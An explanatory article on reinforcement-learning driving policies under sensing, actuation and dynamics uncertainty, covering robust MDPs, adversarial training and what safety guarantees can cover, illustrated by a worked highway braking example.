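# Reinforcement-learning driving policies under several uncertainties at once, and what can be guaranteed about their safety

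## What does a learned driving policy decide, and where does uncertainty enter?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. After each action, the program's surroundings change and it receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts, it learns to favour actions that bring more reward. Researchers who apply the method to cars work mostly in simulators, where crashes do no harm, and often study tactical decisions such as when to change lanes, how fast to drive, and whether to enter a junction. The learned decision rule, usually a neural network, is called the policy, and the car it controls is called the ego vehicle.

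Real driving differs from simulation in several ways at once. Sensor readings of distance are wrong, tyres grip less than in training, and other drivers do things that no simulated driver did. What anyone can guarantee about a policy depends on which of these differences the guarantee covers.

### One decision on a highway

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in the middle lane, with a slower truck ahead and some space to the left. *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024) presents RRL-SG, a policy trained against sensing errors and changed traffic dynamics together. Its input is 15 numbers: the relative distance and relative speed of the six nearest vehicles, plus the ego vehicle's own speed, acceleration and lane. The policy then picks one of five actions, which are to move left, move right, keep going as before, accelerate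 at 1.47 m/s² or decelerate at 2.00 m/s². These two rates are roughly the limits of what a normal driver does.

The policy leaves steering to simpler controllers. In highway-env, a driving simulator with the same five choices, each action only changes a target lane or a target speed, and the controllers then adjust steering and speed to follow that target, according to the Farama Foundation's *Actions* page. By default, the policy in highway-env decides once a second.

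Designers express what they want from the policy through the reward. He and colleagues give a reward of $e^{v/35-1}$ per time step, where $v$ is the ego vehicle's speed in m/s, so driving at 25 m/s gives 0.75 and driving at 30 m/s gives 0.87. They subtract $v/350$ for a lane change above 30 m/s, for the passengers' comfort, and $0.5 + v/100$ for a collision. At 30 m/s the collision penalty is therefore 0.80, which is less than the reward for a single step. A collision is deterred mainly because it ends the drive, and with it all later reward. The Farama Foundation's *Highway* page lists other weights as defaults: −1 for a collision, up to 0.4 for speed (rising from zero at 20 m/s to the full amount at 30 m/s) and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right. A policy that learned from different weights would accept different gaps in traffic.

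Mathematicians call a problem of this shape a Markov decision process, or MDP, and write it as a list of five things:

$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, R, \gamma)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states (every combination of the 15 numbers), $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, and $R$ is the reward function. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the traffic got there. The policy is itself a set of probabilities, one for each action in each state:

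$$\pi(a \mid s)$$

Training tries to maximise the return, the sum of rewards from now on:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward $k$ steps ahead to $\gamma^k$. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) uses $\gamma = 0.95$ with one decision a second, so a reward ten seconds away has a weight of $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. With this discount, a steady reward of 0.87 per step from the next step onward adds up to about 16.5. The ego vehicle loses this amount when it crashes, which is much larger than the 0.80 penalty.

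The last term is the action-value function, $Q$, the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\right]$$

If $Q$ is 15 for moving left and 13 for staying behind the truck, moving left is the better choice. Some methods train a network to estimate $Q$ and take the action with the highest value, while others adjust the policy directly. Actor-critic methods do both, using one network (the actor) to choose actions and another (the critic) to estimate values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes these methods as widely adopted.

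Most of these methods do not specify $T$ explicitly. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) reviewed about 100 papers that use the CARLA driving simulator and found that more than 80% rely on "model-free" methods, which learn from experience without an explicit model of how the world responds. This is convenient for training, but a proof about collisions needs such a model.

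### Where an error can enter

In a plain MDP, the policy receives the true state, the car carries out exactly the action chosen, and the world responds as it did in training. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) relax all three assumptions in *Robust Gymnasium*, using a scheme they call the Disrupted-MDP. Their benchmark mostly uses simulated robots rather than traffic, but the scheme carries over easily to driving. One time step works as follows.

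1. The world is in the true state $s_t$, and an observation-disruptor turns it into $\tilde{s}_t = D_s(s_t)$. On a road this could be a radar that reports a gap of 32 m when the gap is 27 m.
2. The policy chooses an action from what it received: $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}_t)$.
3. An action-disruptor turns the choice into $\tilde{a}_t = D_a(a_t)$. The policy asks for 2.00 m/s² of braking, and worn brakes deliver 1.60.
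4. The world moves on to $s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, \tilde{a}_t)$, where an environment-disruptor may have replaced the transition function of training, $P^0$, with a different one, $P$. Ice does this. So does a driver who cuts in more sharply than the simulated drivers did.

The new state depends on the true state and the executed action, which may differ from the state the policy received and the action it chose. Gu and colleagues also let the disruptor falsify the reward, which matters while a policy is still learning. Disruptions may occur at every step or only occasionally. They may be random or come from an adversary, a second model that searches for the most damaging disturbance within set limits.

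The cutting-in driver belongs to step 4 because of a modelling convention. Li and colleagues note that most work on driving treats the ego vehicle as the only learner and all other road users as part of the environment. Observation uncertainty is thus a fault in step 1, action uncertainty is a fault in step 3, and dynamics uncertainty covers everything that can go wrong in step 4, including human behaviour. These categories can overlap. For example, ice also makes the car brake less than the policy commanded, which an engineer could count as a fault in step 3.

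In the truck example, two of these faults together can cause a collision that neither would cause alone. If the truck holds a steady 20 m/s, the gap initially closes at 10 m/s. Braking at 2.00 m/s² brings the ego vehicle down to the truck's speed after the gap has shrunk by $10^2/(2 \times 2.00) = 25$ m. If the policy starts to brake when the observed gap is 32 m, and the radar and brakes work correctly, 7 m remain. If the radar reads 5 m too long, braking starts at a true gap of 27 m and 2 m remain. If the radar is correct but the brakes deliver only 1.60 m/s², braking takes 31.25 m of the gap and 0.75 m remains. With both faults, the ego vehicle needs 31.25 m but starts braking at a true gap of 27 m, so it hits the truck.

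### Chance and lack of knowledge

Uncertainty can also be classified as aleatoric or epistemic, and these categories overlap with the first set. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance variation in the outcome, while epistemic uncertainty is the learner's lack of knowledge. Hoel and colleagues illustrate both at a junction where buildings hide the crossing traffic. Uncertainty about whether a car will emerge in the next few seconds is aleatoric. If the policy trained only on normal traffic and then meets a speeding driver, the uncertainty about what to do is epistemic.

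In their experiments, a 12-metre truck had to cross an occluded junction in simulated sparse traffic. A policy that maximised the average return drove through at full speed and collided in 10.8% of test drives. A second policy maximised the average over only the worse half of the outcomes it predicted. It slowed down before the hidden stretch and collided in 0.1% of drives, but its mean crossing time was 24.0 seconds, compared with 15.8 for the first policy. To detect epistemic uncertainty, they trained ten networks side by side and treated disagreement among them as a sign of an unfamiliar situation. Crossing cars drove at up to 15 m/s in training, and the tests raised this limit to as much as 25 m/s. Collisions rose steeply with the higher speeds, but stayed close to zero if the ego vehicle switched to a simple stopping rule whenever the networks disagreed too much. With this rule, more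 drives ran out of time.

Each place where an error can enter admits both kinds:

| Where the error enters | Chance variation (aleatoric) | Lack of knowledge (epistemic) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed state | Scatter in radar readings from moment to moment | A sensor fault that never occurred in training |
| Executed action | Small variation in braking force | Brakes worn to an unknown degree |
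| Transition, road surface | Whether the next bend has an icy patch | How the car handles on ice, after training on dry roads only |
| Transition, other drivers | Whether the car alongside cuts in this time | A style of driving absent from the simulator |

"Multiple uncertainties" can therefore mean two things. He and colleagues use it for several sources, such as observation noise and environmental changes. By contrast, *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty "the two principal sources of uncertainty in RL". A policy that accounts for both of these may never have been tested with a faulty radar.

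The line between the two kinds is also less firm than textbook definitions suggest. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use these two categories to cover many different concepts. Uncertainty put down to chance can shrink when more measurements are taken, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes for classification in general. At the hidden junction, a roadside camera would reveal much of what the car must otherwise treat as chance.

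The reverse problem matters more for safety. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that more data can fail to reduce epistemic uncertainty, even though textbooks define it as the part that more data removes. In Young's example, all the training data come from one region, where outcomes are coin flips that carry no information about a hidden fact. That fact determines the outcome in a second region, which the policy is asked about. A million more examples from the first region leave the uncertainty about the second unchanged, while one example from the second removes it. Similarly, more data from dry roads would probably do little to reduce uncertainty about driving on ice. Young also proves that disagreement among networks can fall to zero while real uncertainty remains. Hoel and colleagues add fixed random networks to keep disagreement high away from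 the training data, and the signal worked in their speeding test. Even so, agreement among networks is weak evidence that a situation resembles the training data.

### Robust, safe, guaranteed

A robust policy is one whose performance degrades little under a stated set of disturbances, and it may not be robust to others. In a test in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), random noise in the observations shifted the actions of DARRL, a rival method built to withstand a different kind of perturbation, by more than 0.2 in a few instances. The shifts for the paper's own method stayed within 0.15. The difference is modest, and according to the paper, shifts of this size may cause an unpleasant ride rather than a crash.

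Robustness and safety are separate properties. He and colleagues measure robustness partly by how far a disturbance shifts the policy's action probabilities. A policy that always accelerates, whatever it observes, would score perfectly on this measure but would collide with slower vehicles ahead. The speeding test at the junction shows the opposite case. With the stopping rule, the ego vehicle hardly ever collided, but its performance fell because it often failed to cross in time.

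*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) defines three levels of safety using a function $c$ that is zero or less whenever the car meets a requirement. For example, $c$ could be the required gap minus the actual gap. At the strongest level, $c \le 0$ holds at every time step. At the middle level, it holds with at least a stated probability, $\Pr(c \le 0) \ge p$. At the weakest level, training only encourages it, through a penalty in the reward or a limit on the average total cost.

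*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this last kind of limit is not equivalent to a limit on the probability of a violation. Suppose each second spent too close to the car ahead has a cost of 1, and the average cost per drive may not exceed 1. A policy that follows too closely for one second on every drive meets this limit, as does one that follows too closely for 100 seconds on only one drive in a hundred. But the chance of at least one violation per drive is 100% for the first policy and 1% for the second.

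Collisions are the usual argument for the strongest level. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints wherever a single violation is catastrophic, as in driving, but adds that they require accurate models and some tolerance for overcautious behaviour. Penalties cannot guarantee safety, because even a correctly written reward leaves a policy that may fail in states it did not meet in training, as *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) points out. The methods surveyed in that paper add a safety filter, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions. They require a model that covers everything the real system might do, whether through chance or through the modeller's ignorance, and they assume that the car can measure the full state with bounded error. Many safety proofs for driving also do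 not cover unavoidable collisions that somebody else causes.

A guarantee, then, always has the same form: if these assumptions hold, this event cannot happen, or happens with at most this probability. In the notation of the Disrupted-MDP, one could read

$$\text{if } |\tilde{s}-s| \le \varepsilon,\quad |\tilde{a}-a| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad P \in \mathcal{P}, \quad\text{then}\quad \Pr(\text{collision}) \le p,$$

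where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ limit the errors in sensing and in execution, $\mathcal{P}$ is a stated set of ways in which the world may respond, and $p$ is zero for a hard guarantee. Brunke and colleagues make the general point that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure built into the problem. The truck makes a small instance. If the radar errs by at most 5 m, the brakes deliver at least 1.60 m/s² and the truck holds its speed, then an ego vehicle that starts to brake no later than at an observed gap of 37 m cannot hit it, since it has at least 32 m and needs 31.25. If the truck brakes too, the third assumption is false, and the calculation no longer rules out a crash.

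## Why do most methods prepare for only one kind of uncertainty?

When He and colleagues introduced RRL-SG, they observed that most driving studies assume either no environmental uncertainty or one specified type. Gu and colleagues similarly argue that researchers across robust reinforcement learning design policies to withstand one type of disruption, such as errors in the observed state, which leaves the policies vulnerable to other types.

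Both groups were presenting work meant to fill this gap, so they had a reason to stress it, but later papers mostly support their claim. *ADARL* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) addresses only uncertain dynamics. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) tests two perturbations at once, but both are to physical properties, such as a simulated robot's torso mass and the floor's friction. One exception is *Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests one method under observation, action and dynamics errors on simulated control tasks. Even this paper describes earlier robust methods as typically assuming simplified, independent uncertainties.

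The reason is partly mathematical. Each place where an error can enter has its own theory, which describes a game in which an adversary tries to minimise the return that the policy tries to maximise. Some of these games are much harder to solve than others because they differ in what the adversary controls.

### Changed physics

In a robust MDP, the adversary controls how the world responds. The designer replaces the single transition function of an ordinary MDP with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible ones, and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

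$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[G_0 \mid \pi, P\right]$$

Here $G_0$ is the return counted from the start of the drive. The set might contain every level of tyre grip between dry asphalt and packed snow. The policy still observes the true state, and the car still takes the action the policy chooses.

For an arbitrary set, this problem is very hard. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that even computing a given policy's worst-case return can be NP-hard, which means that no known method has a running time that stays manageable as the problem grows. The proof adapts a classic puzzle, which is to decide whether a map of $n$ towns joined by one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Each town becomes a state, only the starting town gives a reward of 1, and the adversary sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities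 of the roads leading into each town must also add up to 1. The adversary minimises the return by keeping the traveller away from the starting town for as long as possible, and it can push the return down to $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ only if the round trip exists. Anyone who could compute the worst case quickly could therefore solve the puzzle quickly too.

The extra rule is what causes the difficulty, because it ties the roads out of one town to the roads out of all the others. Researchers usually rule out such ties by assuming *rectangularity*. In its strictest form, (s,a)-rectangularity, the adversary picks the worst response separately for each pair of state and action:

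$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}_{s,a}$$

Iyengar and, in the same year, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed in 2005 that this makes the problem tractable, according to *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018). The best worst-case value of each state then satisfies a robust version of the Bellman equation, the standard equation linking the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow it:

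$$V(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{P_{s,a} \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'} P_{s,a}(s')\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

A computer can solve this equation by starting from any guess for $V$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each sweep over the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, about 90 sweeps reduce the error to 1% of its initial size. As in an ordinary MDP, the resulting policy has one fixed action for each state and needs no memory.

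A looser assumption, s-rectangularity, lets the adversary choose separately for each state but requires a single choice covering all the actions in that state. The best policy may then have to randomise so that the adversary cannot prepare for one particular action. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) notes that such a policy can still be computed in polynomial time.

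Rectangularity makes the model of uncertainty less realistic. A wet road affects grip in every manoeuvre, but an (s,a)-rectangular adversary can choose ice whenever the car brakes and dry asphalt whenever it accelerates. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, call the resulting policies very conservative by design, especially when the uncertainty set is large. They also point out that the standard theory lets the environment change at every time step, whereas many applications only need a policy that works in an unknown but fixed environment. A car's load, for instance, rarely changes during a drive.

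If the set is rectangular, the two versions of the problem have the same solution for policies without memory, but they can have different solutions when policies have memory. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a policy chooses between two actions at every other step. One action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the adversary fixes in advance which action is rewarded. A policy without memory can do no better than choose at random each time. With memory, it can choose at random once, see the result and choose correctly from then on. For $\gamma = 0.95$, this raises the guaranteed return from 4.9 to 9.3. Memory gives no advantage if the adversary may also choose a world in which each action works half the time, because there is then nothing to learn.

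### Badly executed actions

Errors of execution fit into this framework quite easily. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two versions. In the probabilistic version, the adversary takes over with probability $\alpha$ and picks the action itself, using its own policy $\bar\pi$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\bar\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t, \tilde{a}_t)\right], \qquad \tilde{a}_t \sim (1-\alpha)\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) + \alpha\,\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

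With $\alpha = 0.05$, the adversary makes one decision in twenty on average. Tessler and colleagues prove that this setting is a special case of a robust MDP with a rectangular set. A braking command that occasionally turns into acceleration is in effect a braking command with less certain consequences. The best policy again needs only one fixed action per state, and their algorithm converges to it. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) gives a later method that learns such a policy, and the number of trials it needs is of the smallest possible order.

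The noisy version applies to continuous commands. The adversary blends its own action $\bar{a}$ into the policy's action $a$, so the car carries out $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar{a}$. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and the policy commands 2.00 m/s² of braking while the adversary commands 1.47 m/s² of acceleration, the car brakes at 1.65 m/s². The car brakes less than commanded, much like the truck with worn brakes in the truck example. In the noisy version, the best policy may have to randomise.

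Action-robust methods are also easier to set up because the designer only has to choose $\alpha$. With a robust MDP, as Tessler and colleagues note, it is often unclear where the uncertainty set should come from.

### False observations

A false reading leaves the world as it is and changes only what the policy is told. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model this as a state-adversarial MDP. The adversary $\nu$ sees the true state $s$ and reports any state from a permitted neighbourhood $B(s)$, such as all states in which the gap ahead differs from the true one by at most 5 m:

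$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[G_0 \mid \pi, \nu\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)),\quad \nu(s_t) \in B(s_t)$$

Evaluating a fixed policy is no harder than before. For each state, one finds the most damaging report, and the repeated sweeps converge as they do in a robust MDP. Finding the best policy is harder, because the policy has to respond to the report, and many true states can produce the same report. A reading of 32 m may mean a true gap of 27 m, where the ego vehicle should brake at once, or of 37 m, where it could wait. The policy responds to "32 m" in the same way in both situations, so improving its behaviour in one can worsen it in the other.

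Zhang and colleagues prove that when an adversary can misreport the state, a randomised policy can beat every deterministic one, and sometimes no memoryless policy is best in all states. In their three-state example, the adversary reports the wrong state at every step. The policy that is best without an adversary then gets no reward, while a policy that acts at random still gets some.

Their theory does provide a fallback. The return that a policy can lose in any state to the strongest adversary is at most

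$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max} \cdot \max_{s}\ \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, measures how far a false report shifts the action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a good reason to penalise such shifts during training, and many later methods do so. As a guarantee it is weak. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the factor in front of the distance is $762\,R_{\max}$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, no policy can lose more than $20\,R_{\max}$ anyway, so the bound is informative only when false reports shift the action probabilities by less than about 0.026.

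Memory could help a policy detect false reports, since a truck cannot be 32 m away now and 60 m away a second later. The original theory left out memory and, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) points out, gave no explicit algorithm for solving the game. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, gave the first algorithm for computing approximately optimal policies with memory. They split each time step in two, so that the adversary chooses the report first and the policy then chooses its action. This turns the problem into a known type of game in which one player sees everything and the other sees only part.

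They also prove that, even with memory, no single policy is guaranteed to be best from every starting state, so the designer must specify in advance how likely each starting state is. In their largest test, they looked 12 steps ahead in the Atari game Freeway. At one decision a second, that would cover 12 seconds of driving, but a motorway has far more possible states than the game.

### Why the theories do not simply add up

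Some kinds of uncertainty are easy to combine. Execution errors and changed physics both take effect after the policy chooses an action, so a designer can put both into one set of possible outcomes for each state and action. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) similarly combines uncertain transitions and uncertain rewards, giving each its own rectangular set and limit.

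The robust Bellman equation can't be applied directly to false observations, because it picks the best action for each true state, which the policy no longer knows. Researchers have extended robust MDPs to partly hidden states, but then the policy generally needs memory, which it must use to estimate both where the other vehicles are and how the car responds. The evidence for one is mixed up with the evidence for the other. Suppose the ego vehicle in the truck example judges its brakes only by how fast the measured gap closes. After three seconds of braking, the true gap is 1.8 m smaller with worn brakes than with good ones. A radar that may err by 5 m in either direction can hide this difference.

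The worst cases also depend on each other. Wan and colleagues argue that when several uncertainties are correlated and affect the same component, their joint effect on performance is often greater than the sum of their separate effects. The truck example shows how this can happen. The ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s, the truck travels at 20 m/s, and the policy never brakes harder than 2.00 m/s². The table gives the observed gap at which the ego vehicle must start braking to be sure of avoiding a collision.

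| What may go wrong | Observed gap needed |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 25 m |
| The radar reads up to 5 m too long | 30 m |
| The brakes deliver only 1.60 m/s² | 31.25 m |
| The truck brakes to a standstill at 2.00 m/s² | 125 m |
| All three | 186.25 m |

The three faults add 5 m, 6.25 m and 100 m to the gap when each occurs alone, a total of 111.25 m, but they add 161.25 m when they occur together. The extra 50 m comes from the brakes, because weak brakes add 6.25 m behind a truck that holds its speed and 56.25 m behind one that stops. A designer who studied the brakes only in steady traffic would set the margin much too low.

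An adversary's most damaging false report can also depend on road conditions. On a dry road, it may be that the truck is farther away than it is, while on ice it may be a nonexistent obstacle, if that makes the car swerve. Two adversaries trained separately, one to alter sensor readings and the other to alter the physics, may therefore not form the most damaging combination.

### What adversaries do to training

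The theory so far assumes that someone can list all the states and compute the worst case exactly. Nobody can do this with 15 continuous inputs and a neural network, so researchers train the adversary too or approximate it by search, which makes learning less stable. According to Zhang and colleagues, adding adversarial states to the training data either makes training unstable and worsens performance in most environments, or gives little robustness against strong attacks. They cite an early attempt on the video game Pong, in which adversarial training raised the score under attack from −21 to −5, on a scale from −21 to +21. In 2026, Herremans and colleagues still describe performance decay and instability as typical of adversarial training. They avoid both by leaving training unchanged and adding robustness only when the policy is in use.

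In an early driving study, *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) trained a simulated car to keep or change lanes on a three-lane road. An adversary could disturb the car's acceleration by up to 0.6 m/s² and its steering by up to 4 degrees, which is 20% of their maximum values, but it could not change what the policy observed. There was no other traffic, so a "collision" meant leaving the road.

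One study compared an ordinary policy with four adversarially trained ones. In the usual training game, where the adversary gains exactly what the policy loses, the adversary learned to apply the largest disturbance almost all the time. Some policies became too cautious, some failed so often early in training that they never recovered, and others adapted to the largest disturbance but coped badly with anything else. Most of the adversarially trained policies were less safe and less efficient than the ordinary one.

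Ma and colleagues clearly improved safety only when they both rewarded the adversary for staying below the maximum disturbance and trained each side against the average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of its latest version. The resulting policy never left the road in tests with extreme random disturbances or against a newly trained adversary. It also left the road less often than the ordinary policy when the steering responded more slowly than in training or the distance between the axles changed, though it was slightly less efficient. Making one adversary useful took two changes to the game, and a second adversary would add another opponent whose strength has to match the policy's progress.

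*Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) addresses false readings with *observation adversarial reinforcement learning* (OARL). OARL searches for the most damaging false reading with Bayesian optimisation rather than a trained adversary network. Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier trials to choose what to try next and needs no access to the inside of the policy. Training then keeps the shift in the policy's actions under these attacks within a fixed bound. In simulated traffic at three densities, OARL improved both driving performance and robustness to false readings, but it does not defend against changed physics.

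This literature does not always distinguish clearly between one source of uncertainty and several. For example, He and colleagues describe a 2023 method, constrained adversarial reinforcement learning for merging from an on-ramp, as aiming for robustness against "environmental uncertainties", which could cover one source or more.

Computing time also discourages preparing for several kinds of uncertainty at once. Methods based on the robust MDP must search for the worst transition every time they update the value function, and Li, Leng and colleagues describe this as computationally prohibitive when the state space or the uncertainty set is large. Each added source of uncertainty enlarges that search.

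Preparing for more kinds of uncertainty also makes a policy more cautious. In the truck example, an ego vehicle prepared for all three faults has to start braking when the truck appears to be 186 m ahead, which is more than six seconds of travel at 30 m/s. In dense traffic, other drivers would constantly fill such a gap. A real car can brake much harder in an emergency than the example's 2.00 m/s², which would shorten the distance considerably, but each added worst case would still increase the margin. A policy prepared for only one source of uncertainty drives at a reasonable pace and does well in any test that contains only that source.

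Gu and colleagues report that researchers often evaluate robust policies in one-off environments, which can be narrow or fitted too closely to the method being tested. Researchers also reuse earlier tests, which helps preserve the pattern. Herremans and colleagues, for example, perturbed the same torso mass and friction as an influential 2017 paper to avoid accusations of picking favourable conditions. This makes results easier to compare, but it also means that new methods face the same disturbances as their predecessors. The simpler problem of handling one kind of uncertainty also remains unsolved. When Gu and colleagues ran existing algorithms on their benchmark, many fell short on the harder tasks even when only one stage of the decision process was disrupted.

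## Does robustness to one disturbance carry over to several at once?

Robustness to one disturbance usually carries over only in part to several at once. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that train a policy against one disturbance and test it against a combination. Most of these experiments use games and simulated robots rather than cars.

The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Erdem and Üre in which an adversary had a single budget of disturbance. It learned how to divide that budget between the observations and the actions of the agent (whatever the policy controls). Sharing the budget makes the comparison fair, because adding a second disturbance on top of the first would also increase the total. Agents trained against only one kind of disturbance remained vulnerable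 to the mix, while those trained against the mix withstood false observations, altered actions and both together. The survey gives no scores, so other work is needed to estimate the size of the gap.

### Training on one disturbance, testing on two

Yang, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference*, used CartPole, a simple control task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. An average score of 195 counts as solving it. They corrupted 20% of the observations with either random noise, which varied as widely as the observations themselves, or adversarial noise, a small error computed to mislead the network. During training the agent received a label for each corrupted observation, but in the tests it had to detect corruption itself.

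| Trained on | Tested on random noise | Tested on adversarial noise | Tested on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 195.1 | 154.2 | 96.3 |
| Adversarial noise | 153.9 | 195.0 | 105.1 |
| Both | 195.0 | 195.0 | 195.0 |

In the "both" condition, each corrupted observation had one kind of noise or the other, never the two added together. The agent trained on random noise scored 96.3 in this condition, below the 154 and 195 it scored with each kind alone, so switching between the two did more damage than either did alone. Training on both removed the problem, at least in this easy task. Training stopped once an agent reached the target, so a score of 195 means the task was solved and hides any finer differences.

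Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, disturbed observations and actions at the same time step in a pursuit game where three agents chase one prey. The adversary could change each observed value by up to 0.02 and each action value by up to 0.05. It first computed a damaging false observation, then a damaging change to the actions the agents chose in response. The table gives the average team reward when the adversary attacked all three agents. All four teams used the same basic learning algorithm.

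| Team's training | No disturbance | Observations only | Actions only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 134.6 | 131.8 | 129.7 | 127.3 |
| Against false observations (PAAD) | 140.4 | 135.7 | 133.1 | 130.7 |
| Against false observations (ATLA) | 122.3 | 119.8 | 115.0 | 113.8 |
| Against harmful actions by other agents (M3DDPG) | 136.3 | 136.5 | 129.5 | 127.4 |

The ordinary team lost 5.4% of its reward under the joint disturbance, and the three robustly trained teams lost between 6.6% and 7.0%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the adversary can tell more easily which changes do harm when the networks are better trained. Robust training still had some benefit, as the PAAD team scored higher under the joint disturbance than the ordinary team did.

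These effects are small. Rewards varied so much between episodes that each average over 2,500 episodes is uncertain by roughly 1.5 points, and the extra damage from the joint disturbance, compared with the action disturbance, was often little more than that. The joint tests also used both budgets in full. When Guo and colleagues instead fixed the total budget, using a different team, limits of 0.03 on observations and 0.03 on actions did about as much damage as 0.04 on observations alone. In this game, an adversary gained nothing by splitting its budget instead of using it all on observations.

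Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, tested agents on five simulated robots while disturbing both observations and actions. Their method, GRAD, keeps a growing collection of policies and adversaries and trains each new policy against a mixture of the adversaries found so far. They trained GRAD on both kinds of disturbance, then trained a new adversary against each finished agent. GRAD earned more reward than the other methods on all five robots, by over 20% on the humanoid. But one of the other methods had also trained on both kinds of disturbance, so part of this margin reflects a better training method. The margin therefore does not measure how much an agent loses by training on only one kind.

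The benchmark by Gu and colleagues can disturb every stage of a decision, but most of the published runs disturb one stage at a time, so they provide little evidence so far on whether robustness carries over to several disturbances at once. In a control task with a simulated running robot, the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to either the observed state or the action. The performance of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, fell quickly as the errors grew, especially if they appeared only after training. In two robot-arm tasks, the researchers changed two features of the surroundings together, such as a door's distance and the height of its handle. ATLA, which trains against false observations, performed worse under these changes than RSC, a method designed for misleading correlations.

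### Several faulty sensor streams in a driving policy

Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, measured how driving policies that combine several kinds of input perform when their information is outdated. The policies controlled steering and throttle in dense town traffic in the CARLA simulator, using a camera image and a set of numbers giving the car's speed and planned route. In the tests with random delays, one or both inputs were ten time steps old on about 30 of a drive's maximum 50 steps. Xiong and Chang compared PPO with SAC, another standard algorithm, and with their own version of DARRL, a method designed to withstand worst-case false observations. The table gives the percentage of drives that ended in a collision.

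| Disturbance | PPO | SAC | DARRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| One input delayed, at random | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Both inputs delayed, at random | 12.0 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Small errors in the inputs, chosen by an adversary | 16.8 | 16.8 | 32.2 |
| Delays, chosen by an adversary | 35.6 | 18.2 | 18.6 |

For PPO, delaying both inputs tripled the collision rate compared with delaying one. Each rate comes from 250 drives, so the counts were 30 collisions and 10, a difference too large to put down to chance. The apparent improvement from 6.8% to 4.0% with one delayed input could easily be chance, as could the smaller differences for SAC and DARRL. Two equally late inputs still match, so PPO may have coped with one delay because the other input was up to date.

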